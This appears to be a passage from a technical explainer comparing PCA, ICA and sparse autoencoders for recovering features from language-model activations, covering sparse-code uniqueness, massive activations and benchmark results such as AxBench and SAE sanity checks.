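ICA has this advantage because it concentrates the useful information in fewer components. It does not find more directions than PCA, and a complete set of components from either method spans the same space. Both methods return up to d components, and in some layers ICA returned fewer because Liu and Han reduced the number when the full set did not converge. The test measures how useful the components are for classification, and they can be useful without matching the network's true features.

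### Rotation in a layer with little superposition

PCA could fail in this way even in a layer with no superposition. The most likely place to find one is a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately using thousands of neurons. The nonlinearity in these layers acts on each neuron individually, which encourages features to line up with neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, many of that layer's neurons came to represent a single feature each.

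Several studies from 2026 suggest that most neurons in language models can be understood individually. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single dominant function, though some are polysemantic.

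Cammarata's percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Researchers also disagree about how far the picture extends to larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

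These findings also provide little evidence about the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition there but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the residual stream has a greater need for compression.

Suppose every neuron in an MLP layer represented exactly one feature. The feature directions would be the coordinate axes, so they would be perpendicular, with no more features than dimensions. PCA would recover them only if the neurons were uncorrelated and had clearly different variances. But neurons for related topics tend to be active on the same texts. If two neurons have variances of 1.1 and 1, a correlation of 0.2 puts the first component 38 degrees away from the axis of the higher-variance neuron. In a layer with thousands of neurons, PCA would replace individually interpretable neurons with mixtures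 of many neurons.

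## Dense codes, sparse codes and tests on language models

PCA also doesn't use the fact that only a few features are active at once. If 20 of a network's 10,000 features are active on an input, those 20 features and their values describe the activation completely. PCA produces a dense code, describing every input with the same set of directions, nearly all with nonzero coefficients. A sparse code describes each input with a few directions chosen from a large set, and the choice can differ between inputs.

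### The two objectives

For centred activations h, PCA solves

minimise the average of |h − UUᵀh|²

over d-by-k matrices U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so k is at most d. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, set this beside sparse dictionary learning, which solves

minimise the average of |h − Dy|², with at most m nonzero entries in each y

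Here the dictionary D is a d-by-K matrix of unit columns. K can exceed d, the columns need not be perpendicular, and each activation has its own list of coefficients y. If K is at most d and m equals K, the limit of m nonzero entries in y has no effect, and the best dictionary spans the same subspace as PCA.

For the triangle of three features in a plane, a dictionary of the three feature directions needs one coefficient to represent a single active feature. PCA usually needs two, because at most one of the three features can lie on a principal axis.

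Sparse coding goes back to 1996, when Olshausen and Field used it to explain the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study by Murphy and others that compared a sparse code for word vectors with a dense code from singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. Precision on an interpretability test was 92% for the sparse code and 46% for the dense one. The two codes predicted human behavior and brain activity about equally well, so the dense code seems to have held similar information along axes that people found harder to interpret.

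Finding the best sparse code exactly is NP-hard because it requires searching through combinations of directions. Interpretability researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that computes all the coefficients in a single step and rebuilds the activation from them. Some SAEs are trained to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, while others keep only the few largest coefficients.

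### When a sparse code is unique

With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many lists y can give the same activation. The sparse one is unique if the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, is large enough.

Suppose y and y′ both have at most m nonzero entries and Dy = Dy′. Then D(y − y′) = 0, and y − y′ has at most 2m nonzero entries. If the spark of D is greater than 2m, any 2m columns of D are linearly independent, so y = y′.

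Directions in general position have a spark of d + 1, so in 1,000 dimensions the sparse code would be unique with up to 500 features active at once, however many features there are in total. Finding that code in practice takes more dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that sparse optimization can work when the number of dimensions is proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. For a single linear map to recover every combination, the number of dimensions must be nearly the square of the number of active features.

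The triangle has a spark of 3, so the condition holds only when a single feature is active. When the first and second features are both active, h = w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so a code that allows negative coefficients could use w₃ alone, which would be sparser but wrong. Requiring nonnegative coefficients, as many SAEs do, rules this out. It also helps with antipodal pairs, which have a spark of 2 and so fail the condition even when only one feature is active.

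All this assumes that the dictionary is known. Learning it from activations requires further assumptions about the data. For example, if two features always appear together in the same proportion, a single direction for their sum fits the data as well as two separate directions and uses fewer coefficients.

Training can also fail to find a good dictionary. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active per sample, so the spark condition almost certainly held. The average cosine between learned directions and the true ones they were paired with was only 0.48 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.81 for a variant that learns its directions in a fixed order.

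### Variance as a ranking of features

A feature's variance is a poor measure of its importance. A feature that has value a on a fraction p of inputs, and is zero otherwise, has variance a²p(1 − p). This is 0.25a² for a feature active on half of inputs and about 0.0001a² for one active on one input in 10,000. The rare feature's value would have to be about 50 times as large to contribute the same variance. Rare features are therefore the most likely to be lost when only the top components are kept, even if the model's output depends heavily on them when they are active.

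Rare but very large values cause the opposite problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from later ones. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens had unusually large activations, but the first component held 97% of the variance.

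The first component corresponds to something the model uses here, but it makes the percentage of variance explained almost useless for measuring how well a method describes everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one component alone would explain 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the first component.

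The effect depends on the layer and the choice of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the share was only 11%.

### The same number of coefficients

Delisle and Tan also compared PCA and SAEs with 64 coefficients per token. They measured the share of variance outside the first component that each method failed to reconstruct. Fixed PCA used the 64 components after the first for every token. Adaptive PCA chose the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token. The SAE could activate up to 64 directions per token, from a set with four times as many directions as dimensions.

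| Model | Dimensions | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Choosing components separately for each token accounts for part of the SAE's advantage. With perpendicular axes, taking the largest coefficients is the best possible choice, so the rest of the advantage must come from the SAE having better directions, more of them, or both. The number of directions probably matters less, since in a separate GPT-2 experiment an SAE with half the standard number left 0.18 unexplained, compared with 0.15 for the full number. Neither experiment tested an SAE with only d directions, or perpendicular axes chosen to make the coefficients sparse.

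The budget counts coefficients but not the information about which directions they belong to. For GPT-2, recording the directions takes about 7 extra bits per coefficient for the SAE, 5 for adaptive PCA and none for fixed PCA. But the SAE had to use some of its 64 coefficients on the first component, which the PCA methods did not. The scores come from training activations, but the SAEs did nearly as well on new text.

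### Interpretability and editing

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses an automated score to estimate and compare how well people could understand the directions. A language model reads passages where a direction is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict the direction's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

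With 150 features per method, SAE directions in the early layers of a small model's residual stream scored far higher than those from PCA, ICA, random directions or individual coordinates. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE was barely better than the alternatives in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that features there are easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the score doesn't measure.

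They also tested whether the directions help edit the model's behavior. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. They ran Pythia-410M on a version of the sentence with a different recipient and copied the coefficients of selected directions from that run into the run on the original sentence. They then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the changed sentence.

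Editing SAE directions brought the model's predictions as close to the target as editing principal components did, with fewer and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But a stronger penalty also made reconstruction worse, so the edited predictions could not get as close to the target, however many directions the researchers changed. This is evidence that a few SAE directions hold most of the information relevant to one task, though they need not match the model's features exactly to do so.

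### Labelled concepts

SAEs have a smaller advantage in tests with labelled concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models). Each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

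| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| SAE direction chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |

The steering score measures how well adding the direction to the activations brings the concept into the model's answers while keeping them fluent and relevant. Prompting alone scored 0.894.

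PCA came last of these four on detection, but the comparison doesn't cleanly test dense codes against sparse ones. Wu and colleagues ran PCA separately for each concept, on texts that contained it, and used only the first component. Subtracting the average of those texts removes whatever they all have in common, including part of the concept, although adding texts without the concept made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to select from the SAE's thousands of directions, but not to select the best PCA component.

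The jump from 0.695 to 0.917 suggests that inaccurate descriptions caused much of the SAE's poor result. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a high detection score on this test is weak evidence that the SAE has recovered the model's features.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that better labels also help steering. They matched SAE directions to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each direction. On the AxBench steering test, SAEs then did nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen did not retest PCA.

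SAEs have even less of an advantage when a classifier can combine many directions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on 113 labelled datasets, some with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of standard methods, including one that uses PCA, gave no consistent improvement. A classifier trained on PCA components can combine them to read out a feature, so it can work well even if no single component matches that feature. PCA does worse when the classifier can use only a few components, as in Liu and Han's comparison with ICA.

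### Doubts about SAEs as a standard

If SAEs do not find the true features either, their advantage over PCA is a poor measure of how far PCA is from those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

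The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. Their training objective, like PCA's, uses squared error, so it favors frequent features for much the same reason. PCA has only 100 components, so it could match at most about 3% of these features. The test was also demanding, with 32 features per dimension. When all features were equally common, one SAE type recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

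Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations, where the true features are unknown, and required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), classifying texts with a few directions (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72).

A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to move by up to 37 degrees, which is typically too little to reach a feature from a random start in a large space. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the SAEs had 73,728 directions. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the closest one to any given feature is typically about 85 degrees away, so it would still be at least 48 degrees away after training. An SAE could therefore score well on these tests without recovering the features. Korznikov and colleagues present this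 as a criticism of the tests and do not conclude that SAEs fail in general.

Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, and the scores were often similar. Text is sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network may preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find directions that respond to single words. Unlike the random copies, the trained models had directions that responded to more varied words in later layers. The scores also differed more for small models, including Pythia-70M, which Cunningham and colleagues used, so this criticism may apply less to their results.

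SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points also differ in the directions they learn. Delisle and Tan found that on average 47 of the 50 directions with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions had no close match in a second SAE. Most of these directions helped reconstruct the first principal component, which an SAE can do in many different ways. PCA determines that component more reliably because its variance is so dominant. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training, most of the top 50 directions recurred across runs in every model, but only 44% to 68% of directions in the whole dictionary did.

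Both methods have a more basic problem, which is that the structure they find in the activations may differ from the features that later layers use. Suppose a model stores a text's language, French or German, and its topic, law or medicine, along four perpendicular directions, and later layers use language and topic separately. Every text then has two active features. A dictionary with one direction for each combination, such as French law, needs only one coefficient per text, so it does better on the sparsity objective even though the model never uses the combinations.

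PCA does better in this example. If language and topic are independent and their variances differ, PCA's two components are French minus German and law minus medicine. Each component separates exactly one of the two properties that the later layers use, although neither is one of the four original directions.
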